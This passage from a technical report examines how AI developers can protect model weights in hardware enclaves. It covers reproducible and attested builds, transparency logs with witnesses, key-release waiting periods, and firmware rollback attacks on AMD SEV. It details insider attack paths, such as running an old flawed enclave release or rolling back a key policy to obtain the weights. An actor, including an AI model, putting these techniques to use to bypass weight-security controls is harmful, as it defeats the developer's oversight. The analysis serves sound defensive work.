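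A developer can avoid both problems by keeping secrets out of the image and supplying them after attestation, as a KMS does with the key to model weights. Secret Network has since released a version for AMD chips that outsiders can reproduce. In its Intel TDX version, the starting measurement and one of four additional measurements matched, but the other three did not, and nobody has explained why.

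For 11 of the 17 projects that Wilde and colleagues could not reproduce, the developers never replied and the cause is unknown. Wilde and colleagues investigated two of these themselves. In one, Mystikos, the binary changed with the folder name and the way the disk organised its files. Correcting the folder name alone did not produce a match. An outsider who finds such a mismatch may be unable to tell whether it comes from a harmless build difference or a backdoor.

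### Why developers rarely fix this

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, half of them academics. One prioritized reproducibility and would not release a version without it. Eight gave it little or no priority. Seven initially took "reproducibility" to mean that others could replicate published results, its usual meaning in research.

Six developers said they had limited control over the build environment. In large organisations, a central team often runs the build servers, so the programmers who write the enclave code may not be able to change how the servers compile it. Customer demand is also weak. The developer who prioritised reproducibility said that customers found it important until they learned what verification involved, and then were happy just to have it marked off on a checklist.

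The cost of making builds reproducible seems modest for an AI company. One team assigned an engineer to the work for five or six weeks, and another developer estimated that it took 5–10% of the development budget over the years. Several months of an engineer's time would be a small expense to protect a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

The four successful reproductions on AMD's SEV-SNP suggest that confidential virtual machines can be built reproducibly, despite one developer's view that they contain too much code for anyone to guarantee it. A GPU serving stack would be a harder test.

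The study is only indirect evidence about AI companies. SGX accounted for 95 of the 115 deployments, while large models need confidential virtual machines and GPUs. Wilde and colleagues could test only open-source projects, and none of the 27 was a frontier AI lab's system for running its models. They also measured how well outsiders could reproduce the builds. A lab rebuilding its own program already has the folder names, compiler settings and library versions, so it should do much better than 37% if it keeps better records than Ternoa did.

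### Builds that run inside an enclave

Some software remains hard to reproduce even after years of work. According to *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), Debian's volunteers took twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible system image, and 2.0% of the packages in Debian's 2023 release still failed to build reproducibly. The paper proposes an alternative, an attested build, in which the compiler runs inside an enclave and the hardware signs a statement that links the source to the binary, so others can check that link without repeating the build.

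1. The build service starts a new enclave from a public image that contains the compiler, a small observer program and a sandbox (a restricted area for running untrusted code).
2. Software in the sandbox downloads the source code and gives its hash to the observer.
3. The build runs inside the sandbox. The observer refuses to change the source hash after this point.
4. The sandbox gives the observer the hash of the finished binary.
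5. The hardware signs a report containing the enclave's measurement, the source hash and the binary hash.
6. The build service publishes the report in a transparency log and destroys the enclave.

The sandbox is necessary because a build runs the project's own scripts. Without the sandbox, a malicious script might replace the recorded source hash with the hash of harmless code. The SolarWinds attack would probably have failed against this design, because a program on the build server could not have changed files inside the enclave.

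Hugenroth and colleagues built the Linux kernel, a major compiler and five of the Debian packages that nobody had made reproducible. They did not have to change any source code. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds, and the builds took 14% longer than on an ordinary server, or 62% longer with a stronger sandbox.

Enclaves may be better at protecting builds than at protecting weights. An attacker who can only read an enclave's memory can steal weights but cannot alter a binary, which requires interfering with the build while it runs. If someone later finds a flaw in the chip's firmware, the developer can revoke and rebuild the affected binaries, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

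To use an attested build, a verifier needs to know the correct measurement of the build enclave, so somebody has to vouch for the enclave's own software. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) addresses this by using StageX to make its build system reproducible, which lets anyone rebuild the image from source and calculate the expected measurement. Kettle runs on AMD and Intel chips, so verifiers don't have to trust AWS, as they do with the Nitro Enclaves in Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype. It also records the hash of every dependency and build tool, so if a dependency or tool later proves malicious, the affected programs are easier to find.

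Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox. Its enclave keeps out the people who run the build server, but the project's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that records the results. An employee who can change those scripts might be able to interfere with the record. This is a significant gap for a developer worried about its own staff, because enclave code authors often write the build scripts too.

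### Proofs about private source code

Reproducible builds are little use to an outsider who cannot see the source. An AI company may want to convince a customer, or a partner that hosts its models, that its serving engine passed certain checks while keeping the engine secret. Kettle can build private source without exposing it to the build server's operator. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, then sends the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

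Imamura goes further by linking an attested build to an audit inside an enclave. Let *h* be the hash of the private source, and let *m* be the measurement of the program built from that source.

1. The build enclave signs a certificate that source *h* produces a program with measurement *m*.
2. The audit enclave signs a certificate that source *h* received a particular verdict from particular tools.
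3. The running program's own attestation reports a measurement.
4. The verifier checks that this measurement equals *m*, and that both certificates contain the same *h* and the same hash of the build settings.

If everything matches, the verifier knows, without seeing the source or the binary, that the running program came from source code that received the stated verdict. The prototype covers only part of this. It runs a security scanner on a Python script inside SGX and produces the audit certificate.

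Reproducible builds would still be useful when a chip vendor withdraws trust in a flawed firmware version. Certificates issued under that version stop being valid, and the developer has to rebuild the program. If the new build has the same measurement, the developer only needs a new certificate. Otherwise, the developer has to replace every running copy of the program.

These methods reduce the number of people a verifier has to trust, but each still depends on someone.

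| Method | What the verifier still trusts |
|---|---|
| Reproducible build | At least one rebuilder who is honest and whose machine and build tools are clean |
| Hugenroth and colleagues' attested build | The enclave's vendor (AWS in the prototype), the build image with its compiler and sandbox, and enough of the log's independent watchers |
| Kettle | AMD or Intel, the published Kettle image, the build tools, and build scripts that do not interfere with Kettle |
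| Attestable Audit | The chip vendor, the build and audit tools, and in practice a neutral company to host the machines |

Imamura wants a neutral host because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its attestation key and forge certificates. A developer that hosted its own build and audit enclaves would have that access and a motive to misuse it.

Trusted hardware may eventually be unnecessary. In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler in a special virtual machine that produces a mathematical proof that the compiler compiled the claimed source. Their prototype uses a small C compiler. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for large builds because the resources they require grow with the amount of computation.

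### Two teams that rebuild every release

A lab that mainly fears its own insiders can more simply have two teams, with separate administrators and infrastructure, each build every release of the enclave program. The lab approves the new measurement only if their results match, so an insider who controls one build system can't add a leak alone. If the developer also publishes its measurements and source code, outsiders can make the same comparison.

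SolarWinds adopted a version of this method after the attack. In a description of its new system, the company says it changed its compilation so that the same source gives the same output. It builds its software in parallel in three isolated environments, which it creates for each job and then deletes (SolarWinds, 2023). Caleb Queern of the consultancy KPMG, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, said that compromising two environments would take an attacker "double the effort". This is true only if the environments are separate. If one administrator can log in to both, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account needs little more effort to compromise both than to compromise one.

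The teams also need separate copies of their build tools, not just the compiler that Thompson warned about. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a backdoor hidden in *strip*, a utility that removes unneeded information from a program after it has been compiled. Both teams must use the same tool versions to get matching results, but each can bootstrap its own copies from source. They cannot do this with NVIDIA's closed libraries, so a match there shows only that both teams used the same file.

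If one employee at the lab collects both teams' measurements and announces that they match, that employee can approve any binary. It would be safer for each team to sign its own measurement and for the approval system to require both signatures. A policy administrator who can edit the key release policy alone could still bypass this check.

Rebuilding adds little delay when the results match. Hugenroth and colleagues' compiler, a very large program, took about an hour to build. If an urgent security fix produced an unexplained mismatch, managers might want to release it anyway, much as LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to speed up releases. A lab could reduce this pressure by also rebuilding every routine release, so that it finds and removes harmless causes of mismatches before an emergency.

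A match proves that the binary came from the source that both teams used. For that to be the reviewed code, both teams must start from the exact version that the reviewers approved, identified by its hash. Rebuilding doesn't reveal a programmer's intent, so both teams will compile any leak that the reviewers missed, just as malicious source like Jia Tan's can reproduce perfectly. Attested builds have the same limit, which Arko and Asad describe as proving "identity, not intent". The second team therefore protects the weights from build operators, but it does not replace a second reviewer.

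## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and public logs of enclave releases

Even when two teams in one company compare their builds, outsiders still have to take the company's word for which builds it approved. A transparency log gives them an append-only record to check, in which they can detect removed or altered entries. Apple keeps such a log for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that runs AI models too large for an iPhone or Mac.

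### How a release reaches users

Apple locks down the whole PCC server, rather than isolating a small enclave from an untrusted host, and leaves out remote login and debugging tools. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, describes how a release comes into use.

1. Apple signs a list of the programs that may run on the server. The server's security chip loads this list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running.
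2. Apple puts the release's measurements in the log.
3. The server starts the release and sends the user's device an attestation.
4. The device checks the attestation and looks for the same measurements in the log.
5. If they match, the device encrypts its request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.

The log prevents Apple from using a build secretly, but Apple could still log and use a harmful one. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a relevant update comes out, so a harmful release could handle users' data for weeks before an outsider could examine it.

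### What outsiders can inspect

In October 2024 Apple released tools for researchers. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use them to list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple also publishes some of the source code and pays up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run unattested code.

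Apple's published source code does not always match how the live service behaves. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note that researchers cannot reproduce Apple's builds. They also sent altered access tokens to the live servers. The source code includes a signature check for one kind of token, but the servers accepted tokens of that kind after the researchers had overwritten the signature with zeros. "One-time" tokens worked for two to five requests. Neither flaw exposed users' prompts.

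A log entry doesn't establish that a program is harmless either. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small simulation of PCC and put two photo-processing programs in its log. Both programs passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough for the researchers to reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly. They found no evidence that Apple does this. A program that leaked model weights could pass the same checks.

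In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Attestation of any component that could leak users' data if compromised must rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple alone still approves all the software, so the change does more to guard against a dishonest hardware supplier than against a dishonest Apple employee.

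ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a major revision of Apple's PCC security guide on 7 July 2026. The revised guide's table of contents includes a section on settings that Apple can change while a server is running. Such settings matter because changing them does not necessarily change the software's measurement.

### A log with four entries

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises any number of entries in one hash. Suppose a log contains four releases, *e*₁ to *e*₄. Let H be a hash function, let *h*₁ = H(*e*₁) and so on, and let ‖ mean joining two values end to end.

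```
            r4
          /    \
        a        b
       / \      / \
     h1   h2  h3   h4

a  = H(h1 ‖ h2)
b  = H(h3 ‖ h4)
r4 = H(a ‖ b)
```

The top hash, *r*₄, is the root, and the log's operator signs it. Changing any release would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the log. To prove that *e*₃ is there, the operator sends *h*₄ and *a*. The device calculates *h*₃ from the release, combines it with *h*₄ to get *b*, combines *a* with *b*, and checks that the result equals the signed root. It doesn't need the other releases. For a log of a million entries, each proof contains only about 20 hashes.

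A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a device saved the root *r*₃ = H(*a* ‖ *h*₃) when the log had three entries. The operator sends *a*, *h*₃ and *h*₄, and the device checks that the first two give the old root and that all three give the new one. If the operator had replaced *e*₁ in the meantime, *a* would be different and one of these checks would fail.

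### Split views and outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can pass both tests by keeping two logs, each internally consistent. *Gyokuro (2026)* gives an example from web security, where the operator shows browsers a log that contains a fraudulent certificate and shows the people checking for fraud a log without it. An insider at an AI company could similarly show the key management service a log that includes a harmful enclave program and the security team one without it.

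Viewers can expose this split view by comparing roots. If the operator has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove the deception. An outside party called a witness can do this comparison routinely. It remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, already does a similar job for WhatsApp's directory of users' encryption keys.

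A device or key service can require signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. Each honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting logs, so the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get both accepted. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough. Raising the threshold to four increases that number to three, but two witnesses going offline would then block every new release.

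*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to trust outside witnesses by running the log inside an enclave. An enclave alone isn't enough, because an operator could run the same approved log software in two enclaves and write different entries in each. Each log therefore generates its own key pair, whose private key never leaves the enclave, and users check that the log they are reading has the same public key as the log the AI service writes to. Users must still trust the chip vendor and whoever wrote the log's code.

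Witnesses don't judge whether a release is safe. Someone still has to read each new entry and decide whether it should be there.

### WhatsApp and Microsoft

WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, runs AI features such as message summaries inside enclaves. The phone checks the enclave's measurements against an outside company's ledger, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Cloudflare runs the ledger, which also includes hashes of the prompts that Meta gives its models (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). A Meta employee therefore can't rewrite the ledger without help from someone at Cloudflare.

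Meta commissioned two audits, which found 49 issues in total, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group began work in January 2025, published its report on 27 August and found 21 of the issues. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), also dated August, reported the other 28, including eight high-severity issues. Meta addressed all of Trail of Bits' findings before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

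Several of these findings concern gaps between what a log records and what a server does. Trail of Bits found that an attacker could compromise the virtual machines through environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. A log containing only software hashes would not reveal this attack. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the software images, which made independent review harder. The log's entries also never expired, so a server could keep using an old release with known flaws.

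Imamura explains that Microsoft researchers' Code Transparency Service can log signed claims about source code, builds, policies and reviews, as well as finished software. In November 2025, Microsoft released a preview of a related product, Signing Transparency, which logs each signature that approves a piece of software (Microsoft, 2025). The security company IOActive tested it from April to June 2025 and reported one medium-risk issue, which has been resolved, and three suggestions for improvement (*Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft's Signing Transparency*, 2025).

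Microsoft uses this log for its own attestation service and for Managed HSM, an Azure service where customers keep keys. A harmful change to either service could put weights at risk by releasing a key to the wrong program. But the log covers Microsoft's software, and a customer's administrator could still edit the customer's own key release policy.

| System | Who keeps the log | Who can refuse unlogged software |
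|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Apple | Each user's device |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Cloudflare | Each user's phone |
| Microsoft's Signing Transparency | Microsoft, in an enclave | Customers and auditors who check the log |

### Who refuses when the secret is the weights

Apple and WhatsApp use their logs to protect users' data, and the users' devices enforce the rule. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* says the "user's device, not Apple, decides" whether a server is acceptable. Apple also writes the software on those devices, so it could weaken the check in an update. But the update would go to phones that outsiders own and can examine, as Dittmar and colleagues did.

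Users' devices can't stop an AI company's employees from stealing its weights, because a thief can start a harmful enclave that never serves a customer, so no customer's phone would check it. Only the key management service (KMS) can deny that enclave the key. The AI company usually runs the KMS, writes the enclave code and reads the log, so an administrator with enough access could approve the harmful enclave, turn off the log check and ignore the alert.

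Users' devices provide an independent check in Apple's system, but an AI company protecting its weights needs a different one. Outside witnesses can prevent the company, or one of its employees, from showing different logs to different people. An outside company can go further by running the KMS and refusing to release the key to unlogged software. Its staff would then control the key, but they could not read the weights without also obtaining the encrypted file. The AI company can reduce this risk further by splitting the key so that neither organisation can use it alone.

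### Logging the rules as well as the code

A policy administrator can steal weights without changing any enclave code, as in the AWS example, where Dana briefly gave herself permission to decrypt. A log of software releases would not record this, so the company also needs to log every change to the key release policy.

*Confidential Federated Computations (2024)* describes a system for processing data from people's devices. The system publishes its data access policies and the enclave software's measurements in Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. A device can refuse a policy that doesn't come with an inclusion proof.

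For weights, the KMS would be what refuses to release keys. Each log entry would need to contain the full key policy or its hash, the previous policy's hash and the identities of the people who approved the change. The log would also have to cover changes to who may edit the policy, and permissions stored outside it, such as AWS grants. Otherwise an administrator could get access without changing the logged policy.

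Shiina and colleagues combine the log and the key service in one enclave. Their log service holds the key to users' saved conversations and gives it only to an AI service that runs approved software and writes to the same log. Before any user data leaves the AI service, the log must confirm that it has recorded the data, the recipient and the reason. This added only 0.44% to the time an AI agent took on a set of tasks. A KMS for weights could likewise record each key release before making it.

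However, the design by Shiina and colleagues relies on deterrence. They assume that a company will not misuse data if its users could find out, because it would lose their trust. An employee who plans to sell the weights and leave the country may not care about being found out afterwards.

### Comparing the time to steal with the time to notice

A log entry gives defenders a chance to act, but a thief can copy a model quickly. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, has about 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 744 gigabytes. The table shows how long sending them takes over a connection running at full speed.

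| Connection speed | Time to copy 744 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 10 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1 minute |

Dana would need even less time if she had already copied the encrypted weights, because she would only have to get a short key. People take much longer to notice a problem. The malicious XZ release was public for 34 days before Freund's warning. An automatic alert can reach an engineer within seconds, but the engineer still has to work out whether the change is legitimate.

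With a mandatory waiting period, the KMS does not act on a new measurement, signer or permission until it has been in the witnessed log for a set time. If an administrator adds a permission at 10 p.m. on Friday and a security engineer reads the log at 9 a.m. on Monday, the waiting period must be longer than 59 hours for the engineer to see the permission before it takes effect.

| Waiting period | When the permission takes effect | Engineer's position on Monday morning |
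|---|---|---|
| None | Friday, 10 p.m. | 59 hours too late |
| 24 hours | Saturday, 10 p.m. | 35 hours too late |
| 72 hours | Monday, 10 p.m. | 13 hours left to block it |

The wait prevents the theft only if it lasts longer than people need to notice the entry, understand it and block the change. RAND's 24-hour wait for code changes would be too short here unless someone also worked at weekends. Whoever blocks the change must not report to the administrator who made it. To keep one person from obstructing every update, the company could let an objection pause an update until a larger group decides.

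An administrator who could shorten the waiting period to zero would gain access immediately, so any change to its length, the list of witnesses or the KMS's own software must wait as well. The KMS also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who controls its host machine might set the time forward. Witnesses could solve this by including the date in their signatures.

AWS KMS makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a master key, but it applies policy edits almost immediately. A developer who wanted a delay on edits would need to run its own KMS in an enclave or have an outside company run one. Even then, the delay would not stop a leak that reviewers had missed in an approved program.

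### Urgent repairs

The most obvious objection is that security fixes can't wait three days. Microsoft warns that attackers now often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Enclaves need urgent fixes too. On 11 August 2026, for example, Google Cloud's *Release notes* recorded a vulnerability in the firmware behind Intel's TDX enclaves.

The KMS can impose a wait on changes that grant access, but it should let a company withdraw a flawed release immediately, because removing access cannot give a thief the key. The company can then run another approved release, or stop serving the model until the wait for the repaired version ends. A three-day stop may be acceptable for an unreleased model that only researchers use, but probably not for a product with millions of customers, so the company could set a longer wait for the research model.

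It could also create an emergency route with a wait of a few hours. This route should require more approvers than usual, including someone outside the company, and alert all of them by phone. Otherwise a thief would describe every harmful change as urgent.

### Binaries that labs will not publish

Apple publishes its PCC binaries, but AI companies may refuse to do the same because their serving software contains trade secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of that software can be highly sensitive. Publishing it would also help attackers look for flaws.

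A log needs only a hash of each release, so witnesses can check that its history is unaltered even if they never see the software. Outsiders can't work out from a hash what the program does. The company's security team can compare each hash with its list of approved builds and investigate any it doesn't recognise. If the company hides the hashes from the public, it can still let chosen auditors read the log.

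The company could show the source and binary to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, or use the proofs about private source code that Imamura proposes. It could also publish only the generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, which contains no secrets. If that loader never gives the key to the serving engine, outsiders could check the code that handles the key, while the auditors looked for ways the engine might leak the weights.

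## The AMD firmware rollback attack and version rules for key release

A transparency log can prove that a company approved a release, but the release's signature and log entry remain valid even if someone later finds a security flaw in it. In a rollback attack, an attacker replaces current software with an older approved version to exploit a flaw that the newer version fixed. The target can be an enclave program or the chip firmware beneath it.

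### How old firmware undermined patched machines

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) studied SEV, the predecessor of AMD's SEV-SNP, on first-generation EPYC server chips. A security processor inside each chip runs firmware signed by AMD, manages the memory encryption keys and handles attestation. A flaw in how the firmware checked signatures let the researchers load their own code. AMD fixed the flaw, but the chips still accepted any firmware that AMD had ever signed, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed version on an updated machine, sometimes without physical access.

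Buhren and colleagues extracted the private attestation keys of three chips. Each key came from a permanent secret in the chip and did not change with the firmware, so a stolen key remained valid after an update.

A stolen key also endangered machines without the flaw. For example, an administrator at a cloud company could tell a fully patched server to move a customer's virtual machine elsewhere, if the customer's settings allowed this. The server would accept the stolen key as the destination's and export the memory in a form that the administrator could decrypt. A key from any SEV chip would work, including a chip that the administrator had bought.

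AMD could have made the chips reject the old firmware by revoking the key that verified it. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Revoking that key also would not have cancelled the stolen attestation keys. Checking the firmware version didn't help either. SEV relied on the firmware to report its own version, as enclaive's *TCB Versioning* explains, and altered firmware could report any number.

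### Keys that depend on the version

Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the attestation key from the firmware version as well as the chip's secret. SEV-SNP does this with security version numbers, counters that a vendor raises so that others can refuse older, flawed versions. On Milan, the third EPYC generation, the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have a number from 0 to 255 (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*).

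The chip starts with a secret root seed, *s*₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a one-way hash function H. In simplified form:

```
s254 = H(s255)
s253 = H(s254)
...
s24  = H(s25)
s23  = H(s24)
```

Firmware with version number 24 receives *s*₂₄, which is the root hashed 231 times. It can hash once more to get *s*₂₃, but would have to reverse H to get *s*₂₅, which is infeasible. AMD repeats this process for each component and derives the attestation key from the result.

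An attacker who breaks into version 23 can therefore sign as version 23 or earlier, but not as version 24. Each of AMD's certificates covers one physical chip with one set of firmware, according to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, so a report signed with the key for version 23 fails when the verifier checks it against the certificate for version 24.

Enclaves can use the same principle to protect files they save to disk. In Intel's SGX, the developer gives each enclave release a security version number, which the signer's signature covers. An enclave can request an encryption key from the chip that is tied to its signer and to its version or an earlier one. Release 8 can therefore open files that release 7 saved, but release 7 cannot open files saved under release 8's key. SGX also mixes the version of the processor's firmware and microcode into these keys. SEV-SNP offers similar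 keys to virtual machines, and enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* notes that this lets secrets move from an older version to the current one.

This ordering lets the developer release updates without copying secrets by hand. But release 7 can still read any files it saved earlier, so after a security fix the developer should re-encrypt them under release 8's key and destroy the old copies.

### Where AMD's protection stands now

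The scheme fails if an attacker gets the root seed, because anyone with *s*₂₅₅ can calculate the key for every version. Shen and Qin did this on a Milan chip using only software. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, which let them run their own code on the security processor. AMD had stopped software from reading the seed's storage but not from writing to it, and Shen and Qin used that write access to recover the seed. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, so a KMS that required the newest version would accept the forgery.

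AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD fixed in 2021 and says it isn't possible on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. AMD told Shen and Qin that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. The 2021 fix does little to protect a developer against server administrators. According to Shen and Qin, Milan's permanent boot code has no rollback protection, so an administrator who controls the server's firmware storage can reinstall the old version, take the seed, and then pose as an updated machine.

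Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. A developer can refuse to release keys to Milan chips. The KMS can recognise these chips because AMD uses a separate intermediate certificate for each product family. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) also provides for a list of revoked certificates, but revoking the whole Milan family would stop attestation for every customer who relies on those chips.

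### What the KMS has to check

A minimum firmware version includes a separate minimum for each component. For example, a Red Hat bug report lists an AMD server with microcode version 213, SEV-SNP firmware version 24 and boot loader version 4. The KMS must compare each number with its own minimum, because new microcode does not make up for an old boot loader.

The same server was running SEV-SNP firmware 24 but reporting 23. The two versions can differ because installing firmware and committing to it are separate steps. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a command that blocks a return to earlier firmware and raises the reported version to match the installed one. Until the server's operator issues this command, they might load older firmware after an enclave has received the key, so the KMS should check the committed version too.

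A version number can also stay the same after a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor. AMD's fix for Milan left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so requiring a minimum version cannot separate fixed machines from flawed ones. AMD lists a separate platform information bit for the fix. ANSSI calls such checks tedious and error-prone, and notes that users can rely on outside software libraries for them. If they do, the library's maintainers help decide which machines get the key.

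GPUs need their own version rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that flaws in an accelerator's firmware or driver could let an attacker read protected memory, switch on debugging features or load an extra program. An NVIDIA GPU's attestation includes measurements of its firmware and driver, which a verifier compares with values that NVIDIA publishes for each version. A match shows that a version is genuine, but it may still be old, so the developer must also decide which versions are recent enough. The driver usually runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so updating it also changes the enclave's measurement and may require changes to both the GPU rule and the enclave rule.

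### A flaw in release 7

Suppose an AI company has made releases 6 to 9 of its enclave program, and each release's security version number matches its release number. Release 7 introduced a flaw in the code that reads prompts, so a specially written prompt can make the enclave run an attacker's instructions. Release 8 fixed the flaw, and release 9 added new features. The table shows which releases can get the key under each of three policies.

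| Key release policy | Release 6 | Release 7 | Release 8 | Release 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the measurements of 7, 8 and 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts any release from the company's signer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires the company's signer and at least version 8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The first policy still allows release 7 because someone forgot to remove it after the update. An employee who can start enclaves takes the old image from an archive and runs it on a genuine, fully patched server. Its measurement matches the policy, so the KMS releases the key. The employee then sends the harmful prompt, which makes the enclave reveal the weights.

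The second policy has the same weakness. It also accepts release 6 and every earlier version, including any test builds the company signed with the same key. Removing one entry cannot fix this because the policy has no list of releases.

The third policy stops the attack, provided the KMS checks the version number in the signed attestation, not one reported separately by the host. But it also rejects release 6, which never had the flaw. If the company discovers the flaw before release 8 is ready, a minimum version cannot exclude release 7 while allowing release 6. A company that wants to keep an older release as a fallback may therefore need a list of exact versions as well as a minimum.

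Raising the minimum affects only future key requests. Running copies of release 7 still have the key in memory, so the company must shut them down. It should also search the KMS log for unexpected key releases to version 7.

The rule also depends on correct numbering. If the programmers forget to raise the number when they fix the flaw, the KMS cannot distinguish the repaired program from the flawed one. A dishonest signer could label a harmful program as version 200, which would satisfy every minimum for years. The KMS should therefore accept only numbers that match a list of known releases.

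### Bring your own vulnerable enclave

The attack on release 7 is what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The name comes from an older trick in which attackers install a genuine but flawed driver to take over a computer. Akamai, an internet security company, looked for a way to run malware inside a Windows enclave and found a signed enclave module, used by Microsoft's Edge browser, with a known flaw.

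An insider can use this technique to steal the weights without writing, building or signing anything. Release 7 passed its code review, two teams may have reproduced its build, and its measurement is in the public log. People did these checks honestly, so the old release looks trustworthy. Adopting enclaves was supposed to end infrastructure administrators' access to the weights, but an administrator can regain it by running an old image and exploiting a published flaw.

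Deleting old images from the company's servers helps a little, but an employee, or a customer who runs the model on their own premises, may still have a copy. Removing the old release's access to the key is more reliable because it works no matter who has the image. A public log can also help if its entries expire.

### Rolling back the rule itself

A KMS inside an enclave also needs protection against rollback of its own policy, which it often stores as an encrypted file on a disk that the host controls. Suppose the company raises the minimum release from 7 to 8, and a server administrator then restores an earlier copy of the disk and restarts the KMS. The program is current and the file is genuine, so the KMS loads the old policy and accepts release 7 again. Version-bound keys don't prevent this, because the same version of the KMS may have saved both the old and new policy files.

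The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. The KMS records the counter's value in each saved policy and refuses any policy whose value is too low. The counter must be kept where the host's administrator cannot reset it, such as in separate hardware or with a group of outside witnesses.

An administrator could also start two copies of the KMS and deliver the new policy to only one. SGX itself doesn't limit how many copies of an enclave can run, so the copies need to check a shared counter before they release a key. If that counter becomes unavailable, the company must choose between stopping the service and trusting a policy that may be out of date.

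### Who controls the minimum version

Whoever sets the minimum version decides which known flaws a thief can still use. In many companies this will be the policy administrator who could also grant themselves access to the key, as Dana did. A company that has restricted such grants must restrict version changes just as tightly, because lowering the minimum from 8 to 7 can also let someone get the key.

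An outage can tempt staff to relax this rule. If release 9 crashes and release 8 doesn't work with the company's new servers, an engineer on night duty may want to lower the minimum and return to release 7. A thief could wait for such an outage or cause the crash. The company can reduce this risk by always keeping two safe releases that work on all its servers.

The company can also program the KMS never to lower the minimum version. To bring back old code in an emergency, programmers would then have to repair it, release it as version 10, and put it through review and signing. This moves the decision from the engineer on duty to the reviewers and signers. But it also makes mistakes hard to undo. If someone sets the minimum to 90 instead of 9, every release stops working until the company signs one numbered 90 or higher. An insider could do this deliberately to create an emergency, so a second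 person should approve even an increase.

Delaying the retirement of an old release leaves less evidence than lowering the minimum version, because nobody has to edit anything. A product manager might keep release 7 available for an important customer, or a cloud operator might postpone committing to new firmware. The company could give every release an expiry date that only several people together can extend. Forgetting to act would then cause an outage, which people would notice, instead of leaving open a flaw they might miss.

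### How quickly to patch

New fixes arrive several times a year. AMD (2026) published one set of EPYC flaws in February, including one in a debugging interface that could expose confidential data. AMD (2026) published another in May. AMD sends platform firmware fixes first to equipment makers, which then supply updates for their own servers, so a developer may have to wait for its supplier before raising the minimum firmware version.

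Vendors often release a fix before they explain it. AMD released its EPYC server fixes for the physical-access flaw in November and December 2025 but didn't publish its bulletin until August 2026. AMD had a fix for an earlier microcode flaw on 17 December 2024 but delayed disclosure until 3 February 2025 to give customers time to install it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025).

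The case for patching chip firmware quickly is strong. ANSSI wants providers to be ready to install such fixes as soon as they become available. Much of the firmware is closed, so waiting gives the developer little extra chance to review it. Testing it on a few servers first can still reveal crashes. The main drawback is greater dependence on the vendor, since a malicious update would spread just as quickly as a fix.

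The balance is different for the company's own enclave program, because reviewers can read the code. If the company rushes out release 8 in a few hours, a dishonest programmer could hide a leak in it while everyone is concentrating on the flaw in release 7. But keeping release 7 running during a two-week review gives anyone who knows about the flaw two weeks to exploit it.

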